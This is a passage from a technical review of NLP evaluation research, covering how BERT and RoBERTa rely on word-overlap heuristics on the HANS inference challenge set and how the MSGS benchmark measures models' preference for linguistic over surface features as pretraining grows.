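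When the premise and hypothesis shared few words, BERT leaned towards non-entailment and missed almost half of the entailed pairs. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse bias. HANS cannot detect it because every word in a HANS hypothesis also appears in its premise. A model could therefore do well on HANS and still reject a correct hypothesis just because it shares few words with the premise.

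### Why overall accuracy misleads

Because HANS has equal numbers of entailed and non-entailed pairs, its overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each:

overall accuracy = (a<sub>E</sub> + a<sub>N</sub>) / 2,

where a<sub>E</sub> is accuracy on entailed pairs and a<sub>N</sub> accuracy on non-entailed ones. A model that scores 99% on the first and 6% on the second has an overall accuracy of 52.5%. This looks like guessing, but the model is following a consistent rule and answers "entailment" 96.5% of the time. Very different models can end up with nearly the same overall score.

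| Behaviour | Entailed | Non-entailed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "entailment" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "non-entailment" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Guesses between two labels | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guesses among MNLI's three labels | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| Almost always answers "entailment" | 99% | 6% | 52.5% |

The overall figure does measure something useful. Rearranging the formula gives

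2 × overall accuracy − 1 = a<sub>E</sub> − (1 − a<sub>N</sub>).

The right-hand side is the rate at which the model answers "entailment" when that is correct, minus the rate when that is wrong. In the 52.5% example, the difference is 5 points, so the model barely distinguishes the two kinds of pair. But the overall figure does not show which label the model prefers, which is the evidence for a heuristic.

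The most informative HANS figure is accuracy on non-entailed pairs. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019), a classifier designed to rely on word overlap labelled none of these pairs correctly.

More recent results show how much accuracy on non-entailed pairs can differ from the overall score. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT models scored about 52% overall, but got only 9.5% of the non-entailed pairs right for lexical overlap, 1.4% for subsequences and 5.3% for constituents. RoBERTa scored about 74% overall and 80.5%, 30.2% and 40.7% on the same three groups, so it handled most of the reordered sentences but still accepted most of the false subsequences. The average of its three scores is about 50%, which is again close to what guessing would produce.

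Accuracy on non-entailed pairs can also mislead when reported alone, because a model can raise it just by answering "non-entailment" more often. Rajaee and colleagues tested a debiasing method that trains the main model together with a weaker one meant to learn the shortcuts. It raised BERT's accuracy on non-entailed pairs from 29.3% to 62.2%, but accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 98.5% to 71.6%. Overall accuracy rose only from 63.9% to 66.9%, so the method made BERT answer "entailment" much less often but only slightly improved its ability to distinguish entailed from non-entailed pairs.

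Some current papers, including *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), report both figures, while others give only the average. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) lists an overall accuracy of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a small model tested by prompting. The score rose to 54.9% when the experimenters amplified parts of the network involved in processing grammar. Either score could come from a model that mostly guesses or from one that nearly always gives the same answer. The second is plausible even without fine-tuning, since *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a much larger prompted model was strongly biased toward one of the two HANS labels until its prompt included solved examples.

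## What a low HANS score shows

McCoy and colleagues inferred from the HANS results that their models had probably learned the heuristics. The argument has three premises:

1. The models answer "entailment" for nearly all HANS pairs.
2. A model that used the heuristics would do exactly that.
3. No other explanation fits the answers as well.

A model that used the heuristics would answer this way, but so would one that answered "entailment" for any sentence unlike its training data. HANS has no pairs with low overlap, so it can't distinguish the two. The SNLI results of Rajaee and colleagues suggest that BERT used the heuristics. Even with ordinary captions, BERT accepted most false hypotheses that added no new words and rejected most that did.

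The claim that models answer "entailment" almost every time, and the claim that nothing else explains it, both need more evidence.

### Differences between training runs

The original BERT figures came from one fine-tuned model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average, but the models differed widely on the non-entailed HANS pairs.

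| Non-entailed pairs | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – Prepositional phrase | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| – Passive | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All subsequence pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

All 100 models wrongly predicted entailment for most of the non-entailed subsequence and constituent examples. On the lexical overlap examples, results depended heavily on chance, and the original model's 0% accuracy on sentences with swapped subjects and objects was at the bottom of the range. Anyone who compares two training methods using one run of each could easily mistake chance variation for an improvement.

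The scores vary so much because a model tends to change its answers to many similar pairs at once. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020) reports strong correlations between the predictions for certain groups of HANS examples, but uniformly low ones for MNLI. If the answers to the 5,000 non-entailed lexical overlap pairs varied independently, an average accuracy of 28% would have a standard deviation of at most √(0.28 × 0.72 / 5,000), or about 0.6 points. The actual standard deviation across the 100 models was 12 points, about what a test with 14 independent questions would produce.

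Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that the same 100 models fall into two groups. They blended the parameters of two models at a time,

θ<sub>α</sub> = αθ<sub>A</sub> + (1 − α)θ<sub>B</sub>, with α between 0 and 1,

where θ<sub>A</sub> and θ<sub>B</sub> are the parameters of the two models. Blends of models from the same group still worked well on MNLI, but blends across the groups tended to do worse, which suggests that the groups had settled on different solutions. The smaller group, with 12 models, averaged only 9.6% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, compared with 30.1% for the rest. Its average on MNLI was just half a point lower.

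The constituent pairs showed the opposite pattern. Models that rejected more of the false constituents tended to be in the group that did worse on lexical overlap and to be less accurate on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues conjecture that these models had failed to learn syntax. A model that does not recognise a clause as a unit cannot follow a rule about such units, so it may avoid the constituent heuristic without understanding the sentence any better. This does not fully explain the scores, because a model that looked only at shared words would also accept the false constituents. Perhaps such models reject some of them by reacting to single words like "unless", which would be another shortcut.

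For each heuristic, models that got more non-entailed pairs right tended to get fewer entailed pairs right. Some of the variation in scores therefore reflects how readily a model answers "entailment" rather than how well it distinguishes the two kinds of pair. RoBERTa models did not fall into clear groups.

### Are the pairs too hard?

Model errors on HANS would be weak evidence of a flaw if people made the same errors. McCoy and colleagues tested 95 Mechanical Turk workers, who averaged 76%, and three linguists unfamiliar with the dataset, who averaged 97%. The linguists' score indicates that the labels are mostly sound. The workers' score indicates that the pairs are harder than ordinary NLI examples, because Mechanical Turk workers had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study by Nangia and Bowman.

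The workers' errors also differed from the models' errors. The workers were 75% accurate on entailed pairs and 77% accurate on non-entailed pairs, whereas the models were almost always right on entailed pairs and almost always wrong on non-entailed ones. Difficulty alone would not make the models' errors fall almost entirely on non-entailed pairs.

The 76% may overstate how well a typical worker does, because McCoy and colleagues discarded 105 of the 200 participants for missing at least one of ten control questions. The hypothesis repeated the premise in five of these questions and negated it in the other five. People who relied on word overlap would still have passed, because they would accept a repeated sentence and would reject "The doctor did not see the lawyer" as a conclusion from "The doctor saw the lawyer" for containing new words. The filter therefore does not explain why the remaining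 workers' errors were balanced.

People also misread some of the kinds of sentences that HANS uses. In a 2001 experiment by Christianson and colleagues, participants read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", and some then answered that Jerry had played the violin. A model's failure on sentences like this is weaker evidence of a shortcut than its failure on pairs in which the subject and object are swapped.

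### Missing grammar or missing practice

BERT might also fail because it cannot tell subjects from objects. This is unlikely, because Goldberg found in 2019 that the same pretrained model was good at matching verbs to their subjects, as in "the dogs play". McCoy and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on MNLI, which is tiny compared with BERT's pretraining data, would have erased this ability. They think MNLI did not show the model how grammar affects inference.

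A model that answers "entailment" because the words match is using a shortcut, even if it lacks the grammar. Whether it has the grammar matters more for how to fix the problem. A model that already has the grammar may need only a few examples to start using it, while one that lacks it would have to learn each construction separately.

To test whether different training data would help, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new HANS-like pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its original size. BERT and ESIM then scored at or near 100% on every part of HANS, and their accuracy on MNLI rose slightly. SPINN scored at least 90% on every part. DAM still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right, as expected from a model that does not receive word order.

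The models could have achieved this by memorising the 30 kinds of pair in HANS. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment five times, leaving six kinds out of the added data each time and testing the models on those six. The table shows some of BERT's results.

| Kind of pair left out of training | Correct label | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | Non-entailment | 100% |
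| Clause after a verb such as "said" | Non-entailment | 98% |
| Relative clause, lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 84% |
| Conjunction, lexical overlap | Non-entailment | 8% |
| Passive | Non-entailment | 0% |
| Passive | Entailment | 0% |

BERT's success on swapped subjects and objects shows that it can transfer what it learns to a new construction, but the passives show that new training data can also create a new shortcut. When McCoy and colleagues included only entailed passives in the training data, BERT accepted every passive pair in the test. When they included only non-entailed passives, it rejected every pair, even the entailed ones, all of which it had got right before any HANS-like training. It had apparently learned to associate the passive itself with whichever label it saw in training.

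McCoy and colleagues tested BERT on comparisons written by Dasgupta and colleagues, in which the hypothesis swaps the two things compared. HANS contains no comparisons. Training on HANS-like pairs raised accuracy on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short ones, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suggest that accuracy rose more on the short examples because most HANS sentences are short.

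### A few hundred swapped sentences

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* tests more directly whether BERT lacks knowledge of grammar or just doesn't apply it. The experimenters took hypotheses from MNLI and swapped their subjects and objects. For example, they paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained 15 BERT models with each amount.

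Adding 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, raised BERT's average accuracy on HANS's swapped subjects and objects from 19% to 100%. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy also rose on other constructions, from 41% to 89% on non-entailed pairs with prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on those with relative clauses. Adding randomly shuffled sentences with random labels did not help. So few examples are unlikely to have taught BERT the grammar of these other constructions, so it had probably learned much of it already.

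The models also answered "entailment" less often when the premise did entail the hypothesis. The table shows how often they gave that answer before and after the addition of 1,215 pairs. The gap between a model's rates on entailed and non-entailed pairs measures how well it tells them apart.

| Heuristic | Entailed pairs accepted | Non-entailed pairs accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 96% → 77% | 72% → 27% | 24 → 50 points |
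| Subsequence | 99% → 85% | 95% → 77% | 4 → 8 points |
| Constituent | 99% → 97% | 87% → 82% | 12 → 15 points |

The models became much better at judging lexical overlap pairs but hardly any better at the other two kinds. Overall accuracy on HANS rose only from 57% to 62%.

Passives were again an exception. After training with 1,215 swapped pairs, the models accepted 67% of the entailed passives and 87% of the non-entailed ones, so they did worse than guessing. Adding passive sentences instead of swapped pairs did not help either. The study suggests that BERT's pretraining may not have given it a good enough representation of the passive.

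The training examples may also have taught the models to reject any hypothesis that reverses the order of the nouns. That rule fails on passives, because "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". The rule cannot explain all the results, though, because the models also improved on false hypotheses that keep the nouns in order, such as "The banker called the tourists" for the premise "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw".

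### How much depends on rare counterexamples

If a few hundred added examples can change a model's behaviour so much, the few counterexamples already in MNLI may matter too. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 non-entailed pairs whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, less than 0.2% of the training set. McCoy and colleagues had found 261, probably because the two groups matched words differently.

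Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those with the highest overlap. Accuracy on HANS fell as they removed more. Once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50%, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. They conclude that pretraining helps a model learn from rare exceptions but does not let it handle patterns missing from the training data.

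This fits the differences between models trained on the same MNLI data. BERT scored 49.9% on HANS without pretraining and 62.5% with it, and RoBERTa-large, a bigger model with about ten times as much pretraining text, scored 77.1%. The fit is imperfect because, although about 85% of the 727 counterexamples are of the lexical overlap type, the smaller RoBERTa-base beat BERT by similar margins on lexical overlap (12.7 points), subsequence (11.2) and constituent pairs (10.9).

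Tu and colleagues also found that accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth pass through the training data, although accuracy on MNLI levelled off after three. Rajaee and colleagues found less benefit from longer training. Training for 20 passes instead of three raised BERT's HANS score from 63.9% to 65.8%, which is within the variation between runs, and did not raise RoBERTa's.

Rajaee and colleagues also found that extra training can improve a model's accuracy on HANS even when it doesn't repeat the counterexamples. They took a BERT model already trained on MNLI and trained it further on 66,000 MNLI examples that a simpler model had failed to learn or had forgotten. This raised its accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs from 29.3% to 55.9%, and removing the HANS-like examples from the extra training made little difference. The model may still need to see the counterexamples once,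 though, because its original training on all of MNLI had included them.

Rajaee and colleagues also tested BERT before fine-tuning and found no preference for either label. A few training examples were enough to create a preference for "entailment", and balancing those examples for overlap partly prevented it. The shortcut therefore seems to arise during fine-tuning.

### Evidence from inside BERT

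The evidence so far comes from models' answers, but *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024) examined BERT's attention heads, the components that determine which other words influence the model's representation of a word. The researchers removed as many components as they could from a BERT model trained on MNLI while keeping its answers close to the originals. With 70% of the components removed, the model still scored about 75% on MNLI but rejected almost none of the false HANS hypotheses they focused on. Much of BERT's success on MNLI therefore does not require the processing that HANS tests.

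Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the procedure with different random seeds, and nine attention heads remained every time. Four of the nine link words in the premise to the same words in the hypothesis, as one would expect if BERT relied on overlap. But correct inference also requires comparing words. When they removed these heads from the full model, its HANS performance got much worse. The parts of BERT that handle grammar seem to build on the parts that detect overlap, so removing the latter does not remove the shortcut.

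### The opposite error

A model that labels almost every pair "non-entailment" can also get a low overall score on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT on MNLI with Abstract Meaning Representations (AMRs), graphs that show who did what to whom in a sentence, hoping the graphs would draw the model's attention to meaning. The table compares models given only the text, the text with a written-out graph, or only the graph. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

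| Input | HANS accuracy | Pairs labelled "entailment" | Entailed pairs accepted | Non-entailed pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 52% | 94.7% | 97% | 93% |
| Text and graph | 47% | 13.4% | 10% | 16% |
| Graph | 51% | 98.3% | 99% | 97% |

The paper's main text and table of predictions both show that the graph-only models tend to predict entailment, which fits its explanation that these models rely on overlap between the graphs. An appendix lists non-entailment instead, but this is evidently a mistake.

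All three overall scores are close to 50%, but the models that received both text and graph made the opposite error from the other two. They even rejected "The bankers waited" as a conclusion from "Clearly the bankers waited". They would score about 84% on non-entailed pairs alone, far above ordinary BERT, although they were slightly worse than chance at telling entailed pairs from non-entailed ones. Min and colleagues could not pinpoint the cause. These models scored 83% on MNLI, so their ordinary test results would not have revealed the problem.

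### What low and high scores support

A low HANS score is good evidence that a model uses the heuristics if it labels nearly all pairs as entailment, whether or not they are entailed, and does so in several training runs. The conclusion applies only to that model after that training, and to the constructions it failed on. It doesn't show that the pretrained model lacks knowledge of grammar, since a few hundred training examples may be enough to bring that knowledge out.

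A high HANS score supports a narrower conclusion than it may seem to, especially if the training data included HANS-like pairs. When Tu and colleagues trained models on HANS examples, every model quickly reached 100%. They then did the same with PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" PAWS sentences are longer and more varied, and the models struggled to reach 90% even with nearly 12,000 training examples.

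If a model has not been trained on HANS-like examples, high accuracy on both labels shows that it is not simply following the heuristics on these 30 kinds of pair, but it may still rely on word overlap elsewhere. RoBERTa-large scored 77.1% on HANS after training on MNLI, but only 39.5% on PAWS after training on ordinary question pairs. The tasks and training data differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but a good result on HANS does not guarantee one on PAWS.

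## MSGS and the choice between two rules that fit the training data

BERT probably encodes more grammar than it uses after training on MNLI. Warstadt and colleagues built MSGS to study this gap. For each grammatical feature, they test whether a pretrained model can learn to sort sentences by it, and whether the model relies on it when a surface feature would work just as well. HANS cannot separate these questions cleanly, because entailment depends on grammar, word meaning and world knowledge together. The MSGS tasks are simpler, and each depends on a single grammatical feature.

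### Inductive bias

Every finite training set fits more than one rule, and a learner's tendency to prefer certain rules is its inductive bias. *How to Plant Trees in LMs* (Mueller and Linzen, 2023) uses the term for anything that leads a model to generalise in one way rather than another. It gives the example "Can you repeat what the senator next to the cats said?" A model that had learned to treat the noun nearest a verb as its subject would conclude that the cats said something. This rule works for many simple sentences, so training only on such sentences would not correct it.

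A model's inductive bias depends on its pretraining as well as its architecture, so two models with the same architecture but different pretraining can learn different rules from the same labelled examples.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The design of MSGS is named after an argument about how children learn language. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, explain it with English questions. A child who hears "The cat has gone" and "Has the cat gone?" could conclude that a question moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, or that it moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. For "The man who is going has seen the cat", the first rule gives "Has the man who is going seen the cat?" and the second gives "Is the man who going has seen the cat?" Children learning English never settle on the second rule. Noam Chomsky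 argued that what children hear favours neither rule, so their preference for the first must be innate. His critics reply that children do hear some sentences that distinguish the rules, or that the rest of the language gives them indirect evidence.

Experimenters can create such a shortage of evidence on purpose. Wilson (2006), in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*, gave people very limited evidence of a new sound pattern and then tested how they extended it to other sounds. Experimenters can do the same with a language model by fine-tuning it on examples that fit two rules, then testing it on examples where the rules give different answers.

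Warstadt and Bowman did this with BERT shortly before MSGS appeared. In one of their four tasks, BERT had to detect whether the verb in an embedded clause was in the past tense. That verb always came before the main verb in training, as in "The critic who sang arias praised a lady", but after it in the test, as in "The critic praised a lady who sang arias". They fine-tuned BERT 20 times on each task and counted how often it classified both sentences of a test pair correctly, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The median was above 99% for the past-tense task and for one on questions, above 92% for one on words like "himself", and close to 0% for one on words like "any" that normally need a negation.

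The fourth task also exposed a weakness of the design, because six of the 20 models followed neither of the two rules that Warstadt and Bowman had in mind. These models grouped together sentences with a word like "any" near the end, perhaps because of the word's position in the sentence or in the main clause. Experimenters can rule out particular alternative rules, but not every possible one. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that if an accidental surface rule had a 1 in 4 chance of imitating the grammatical rule in each task, it would do so in at least three of the four tasks about 5% of the time. This estimate assumes that the tasks are independent, which is doubtful for a single pretrained model.

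The earlier experiments also had no models with less pretraining to compare with BERT. And three of the tasks required judging whether a sentence was grammatical, so BERT could have relied on a rule it had already learned in pretraining instead of forming a new one. MSGS addresses both problems. It includes a series of models with different amounts of pretraining, and its tasks require classifying sentences by arbitrary properties unrelated to whether they are grammatical.

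### Nine features and twenty conflicts

MSGS has four linguistic and five surface features. Each is a yes-or-no question about a sentence.

| Type | Feature | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb? | "The cats slept" | "The cats meow" |
| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Does it have an adjective? | "Lincoln was tall" | "Lincoln was president" |
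| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it a control construction? | "Sue is eager to sleep" | "Sue is likely to sleep" |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Is the main verb in the "-ing" form? | "Cats who eat mice are purring" | "Cats who are eating mice purr" |
| Surface | Absolute position | Is the first word "the"? | "The cat chased a mouse" | "A cat chased a mouse" |
| Surface | Length | Is it longer than a set number of words? | "The cat chased a mouse" | "The cat meowed" |
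| Surface | Lexical content | Does it contain "the"? | "That cat chased the mouse" | "That cat chased a mouse" |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? | "The cat chased a mouse" | "A cat chased the mouse" |
| Surface | Orthography | Is it in title case? | "The Cat Chased a Mouse" | "The cat chased a mouse" |

In a control construction, the subject has a role with both predicates. In "Sue is eager to sleep", Sue is the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. In "Sue is likely to sleep", she is only the one who would sleep, because "likely" describes the whole event. The two sentences look alike, so telling them apart requires knowledge of how "eager" and "likely" behave.

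The surface features depend only on a sentence's words, their positions and its capitalization. Recognizing the linguistic features requires knowledge that isn't visible in the string. For example, "slept" is in the past tense but has no "-ed" ending to mark it. Each feature covers only a narrow part of the broad category it represents.

Pairing each linguistic feature with each surface feature gives 4 × 5 = 20 ambiguous tasks, each with 50,000 sentences. Nine control tasks, each with 30,000 sentences, test whether a model can learn each feature when no competing feature predicts the label. If a model cannot learn a feature, its use of the other feature in an ambiguous task is not evidence of a preference.

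### One task in full

For the task introduced earlier, which contrasts the "-ing" form of the main verb with the word "the", a program generates sentences in groups of eight, one for each combination of the linguistic feature, the surface feature and the set of templates.

| Purpose | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing"? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" | Yes | Yes |
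| Training | "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" | No | No |
| Inoculation | "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase" | Yes | No |
| Inoculation | "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase" | No | Yes |
| Test | "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" | Yes | No |
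| Test | "These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children" | No | Yes |
| Auxiliary | "These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children" | Yes | Yes |
| Auxiliary | "These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children" | No | No |

The label always depends on whether the main verb ends in "-ing", but in the training sentences the presence of the word "the" predicts it equally well. Each of the eight sentences has one verb ending in "-ing", either in the main clause or in an embedded one, so a model cannot predict the label just by checking whether a sentence contains such a verb.

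The test sentences come from different templates than the training sentences, because a model can memorise arbitrary labels for sentence patterns it has already seen. For some features, Warstadt and colleagues also divide the vocabulary, so a model trained on one group of irregular verbs, for example, is tested on another. The oddness of the sentences should not matter, because plausibility is unrelated to any of the nine features.

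The auxiliary sentences use the new templates but keep the two rules in agreement, so they show whether a model can apply either rule to the new sentences. Suppose a model had instead learned to check whether the first verb ends in "-ing". This check works for the two training sentences above and gives the same answers as the rule about "the" on the two test sentences, so the model would seem to be using "the". But it would get both auxiliary sentences wrong, while a model that used "the" would get them right. The full task varies the order of the clauses, which makes this particular mistake less likely.

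### The linguistic bias score

The linguistic bias score (LBS) is the Matthews correlation coefficient, the measure that researchers also use for the strength of planted cues. Here it compares a model's answers on the test sentences with the labels that the linguistic rule assigns. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, give the formula as

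(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and TN are the numbers of positive and negative sentences that the model labels correctly. FP is the number of negative sentences it labels positive, and FN is the number of positive sentences it labels negative. The surface rule gives the opposite of the correct label on every test sentence, so each error matches the surface rule, and a model that always follows that rule scores −1.

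Suppose that a test has 500 positive and 500 negative sentences, and that a model follows the linguistic rule on 800 of them, with its errors divided equally. Then TP and TN are 400, and FP and FN are 100, which gives

(400 × 400 − 100 × 100) / √(500 × 500 × 500 × 500) = 150,000 / 250,000 = 0.6.

On a balanced test, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1 if the errors are split equally between the two classes. At the same accuracy, an unequal split moves the score further from zero.

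| Sentences on which the model follows the linguistic rule | Division of the errors | LBS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 1 |
| 800 | 100 positive, 100 negative | 0.6 |
| 800 | All 200 negative | 0.65 |
| 500 | 250 positive, 250 negative | 0 |
| 500 | All 500 negative | 0 |
| 200 | 400 positive, 400 negative | −0.6 |
| 0 | 500 positive, 500 negative | −1 |

In the fifth row, the model labels every sentence positive, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman show why 0 is a sensible value to assign in this case. An LBS near 0 can therefore come from a model that guesses, always gives the same label, or follows the linguistic rule in some templates and the surface rule in others.

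### Inoculation

Two models that both follow the surface rule when no training sentence contradicts it can still differ in how much contrary evidence it takes to change their behavior. To measure this, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with inoculation sentences, which contradict the surface rule. A model that needs fewer of them to switch to the linguistic rule has a stronger linguistic bias.

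Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) introduced the method in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* to find out why models fail on challenge sets. They took a model trained on an ordinary dataset, trained it further on a few challenge examples and tested it on both kinds of data. If it did well on both, the original data had probably lacked variety. If its scores didn't change, the problem was probably in the model itself. If its score on the original test fell, this suggested that the two datasets conflicted in some way.

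All three outcomes occurred with models trained on MNLI. One challenge set added the meaningless words "and true is true" to each hypothesis. After further training on 100 examples from this set, ESIM closed more than 90% of the gap between its MNLI score and its score on the set. Misspelled words remained difficult after further training. On a set about numbers, 100 examples closed the whole gap, but ESIM became much less accurate on MNLI. ESIM had probably not learned arithmetic. More than a third of the hypotheses in that set contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled neutral, so a few simple rules could get over 80% of the examples right.

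Liu and colleagues' third outcome could also occur in MSGS, since a model can respond to inoculation by learning another shortcut. Testing on new templates makes this less likely. MSGS also mixes the inoculation sentences into the training data from the start, whereas Liu and colleagues gave theirs to a model that had already learned its rule. As in MSGS, the swapped sentences that improved BERT's performance on HANS were in its training data from the start.

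### Thirteen models

Warstadt and colleagues pretrained their own RoBERTa models on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They trained 25 models on each of the three smaller amounts and 10 on the largest. From each group they kept three models of equal size that were best at predicting hidden words. They added the public RoBERTa-base as a thirteenth model and estimated that it was pretrained on 30 billion words.

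They fine-tuned each model on the nine control tasks and on the 20 ambiguous tasks with four amounts of inoculation, including none, and repeated everything with three learning rates. That makes

13 × 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 3,471 runs.

A model's results on an ambiguous task counted only if it had learned both of the task's features in the control tasks. If a combination of model and learning rate had a Matthews correlation below 0.7 on a control task, it was excluded from every ambiguous task with the same feature. On a balanced test set with errors split equally between the two classes, a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to 85% accuracy.

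### Learned early, preferred late

Most models scored close to the maximum on most of the control tasks, even on new templates. The exceptions were the tasks on adjectives and control constructions, where models with less than 100 million words of pretraining did poorly. Because these failures were excluded, the ambiguous results for the smallest amounts of pretraining are based largely on the other two linguistic features.

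In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) examined the same 12 models and the public one in other ways. In one test, they left each model unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict grammatical information, such as parts of speech, from the model's internal representations. About 90% of the possible improvement on syntactic information came with the first 10 million words of pretraining data. In another test, the models had to give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one that differed by a single edit. Models trained on 100 million words came within 9 percentage points of human accuracy, and training on about 29.9 billion more words added only 6 points.

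The preference for linguistic features came much later. Without inoculation, only the public RoBERTa-base showed a consistent linguistic bias across the 20 tasks, and it still followed the surface rule much of the time. All the other models clearly preferred surface rules. The table shows how much inoculation each group needed before it began to prefer the linguistic rule.

| Words of pretraining | Inoculation at which the linguistic rule overtakes the surface rule | Sentences per 10,000 |
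|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Change still incomplete at 1% | More than 100 |
| 10 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | Between 0.3% and 1% | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | Between 0.1% and 0.3% | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | Already partway through the change at 0% | 0 |

Models pretrained on 10 million words could learn some linguistic features well, but a model needed more than a billion words to prefer them regularly. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit of large-scale pretraining comes from learning which features matter. They suggest that this explains why language models became widely useful for other tasks only when pretraining reached billions of words. Zhang and colleagues found a similar delay on harder language understanding tasks, where scores rose fastest beyond a billion words. But those tasks also require common sense and factual knowledge,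 so a stronger linguistic bias may not be the reason.

The models differ in more than the amount of pretraining text. RoBERTa-base, the only model trained on more than a billion words, also had news and web pages in its pretraining text, which could account for part of its advantage. The models trained on 1 million words had 6 layers and 45 million parameters, compared with 12 layers and 125 million parameters for the rest. Warstadt and colleagues chose the smaller size to avoid overfitting, but size itself could affect the results. Mueller and Linzen, working with a different type of model, found that reducing the number of layers weakened the preference for grammatical rules far more than making the layers narrower did. The comparison between 10 million and 1 billion words is less confounded, because those nine models have the same architecture and draw on the same sources.

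### Which surface features attract the models

The results also varied between pairs of features. The models relied most on title case, followed by the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a". They relied least on sentence length, and most of the models used the linguistic feature rather than length without any inoculation.

RoBERTa-base usually classified sentences by the linguistic feature rather than by the presence of "the", even though that word predicted every training label. No other model did this without inoculation. Title case was harder to overcome. When the two possible rules were title case and irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 inoculation sentences in 10,000 before it adopted the linguistic rule. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and those pretrained on 1 million never adopted it.

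A model's overall result therefore depends on which surface features the test includes. If MSGS had used sentence length alone, most of the models would have seemed to have a linguistic bias, and if it had used title case alone, hardly any would have.

### Why an available feature can go unused

*What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that when two features predict the label equally well, a network tends to strengthen the one that was easier to read from its representations before training. Sometimes the network favours the easier feature even when the harder one predicts the label better.

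Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, tested a similar idea on language models. They measured how easily a classifier can learn to detect a feature by counting the bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender divides the data into portions, trains a classifier on the portions sent so far and uses it to encode the next one. For labels with K possible values, the total is

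L = t<sub>1</sub> log<sub>2</sub> K − Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(labels of portion i + 1 | sentences of portion i + 1),

where t<sub>1</sub> is the number of examples in the first portion and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability assigned by a classifier trained on the first i portions. A label that the classifier predicts with a probability of 99% costs about 0.01 bits, and one that it can only guess between two options costs 1 bit. An easy feature therefore has a low total, because the classifier soon becomes accurate.

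Lovering and colleagues first tested a small network on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious cue was the presence of the number 2. When the correct rule was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contradicted the cue. When the correct rule was that the first and last numbers were equal, which took roughly a thousand times as many bits, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the cue.

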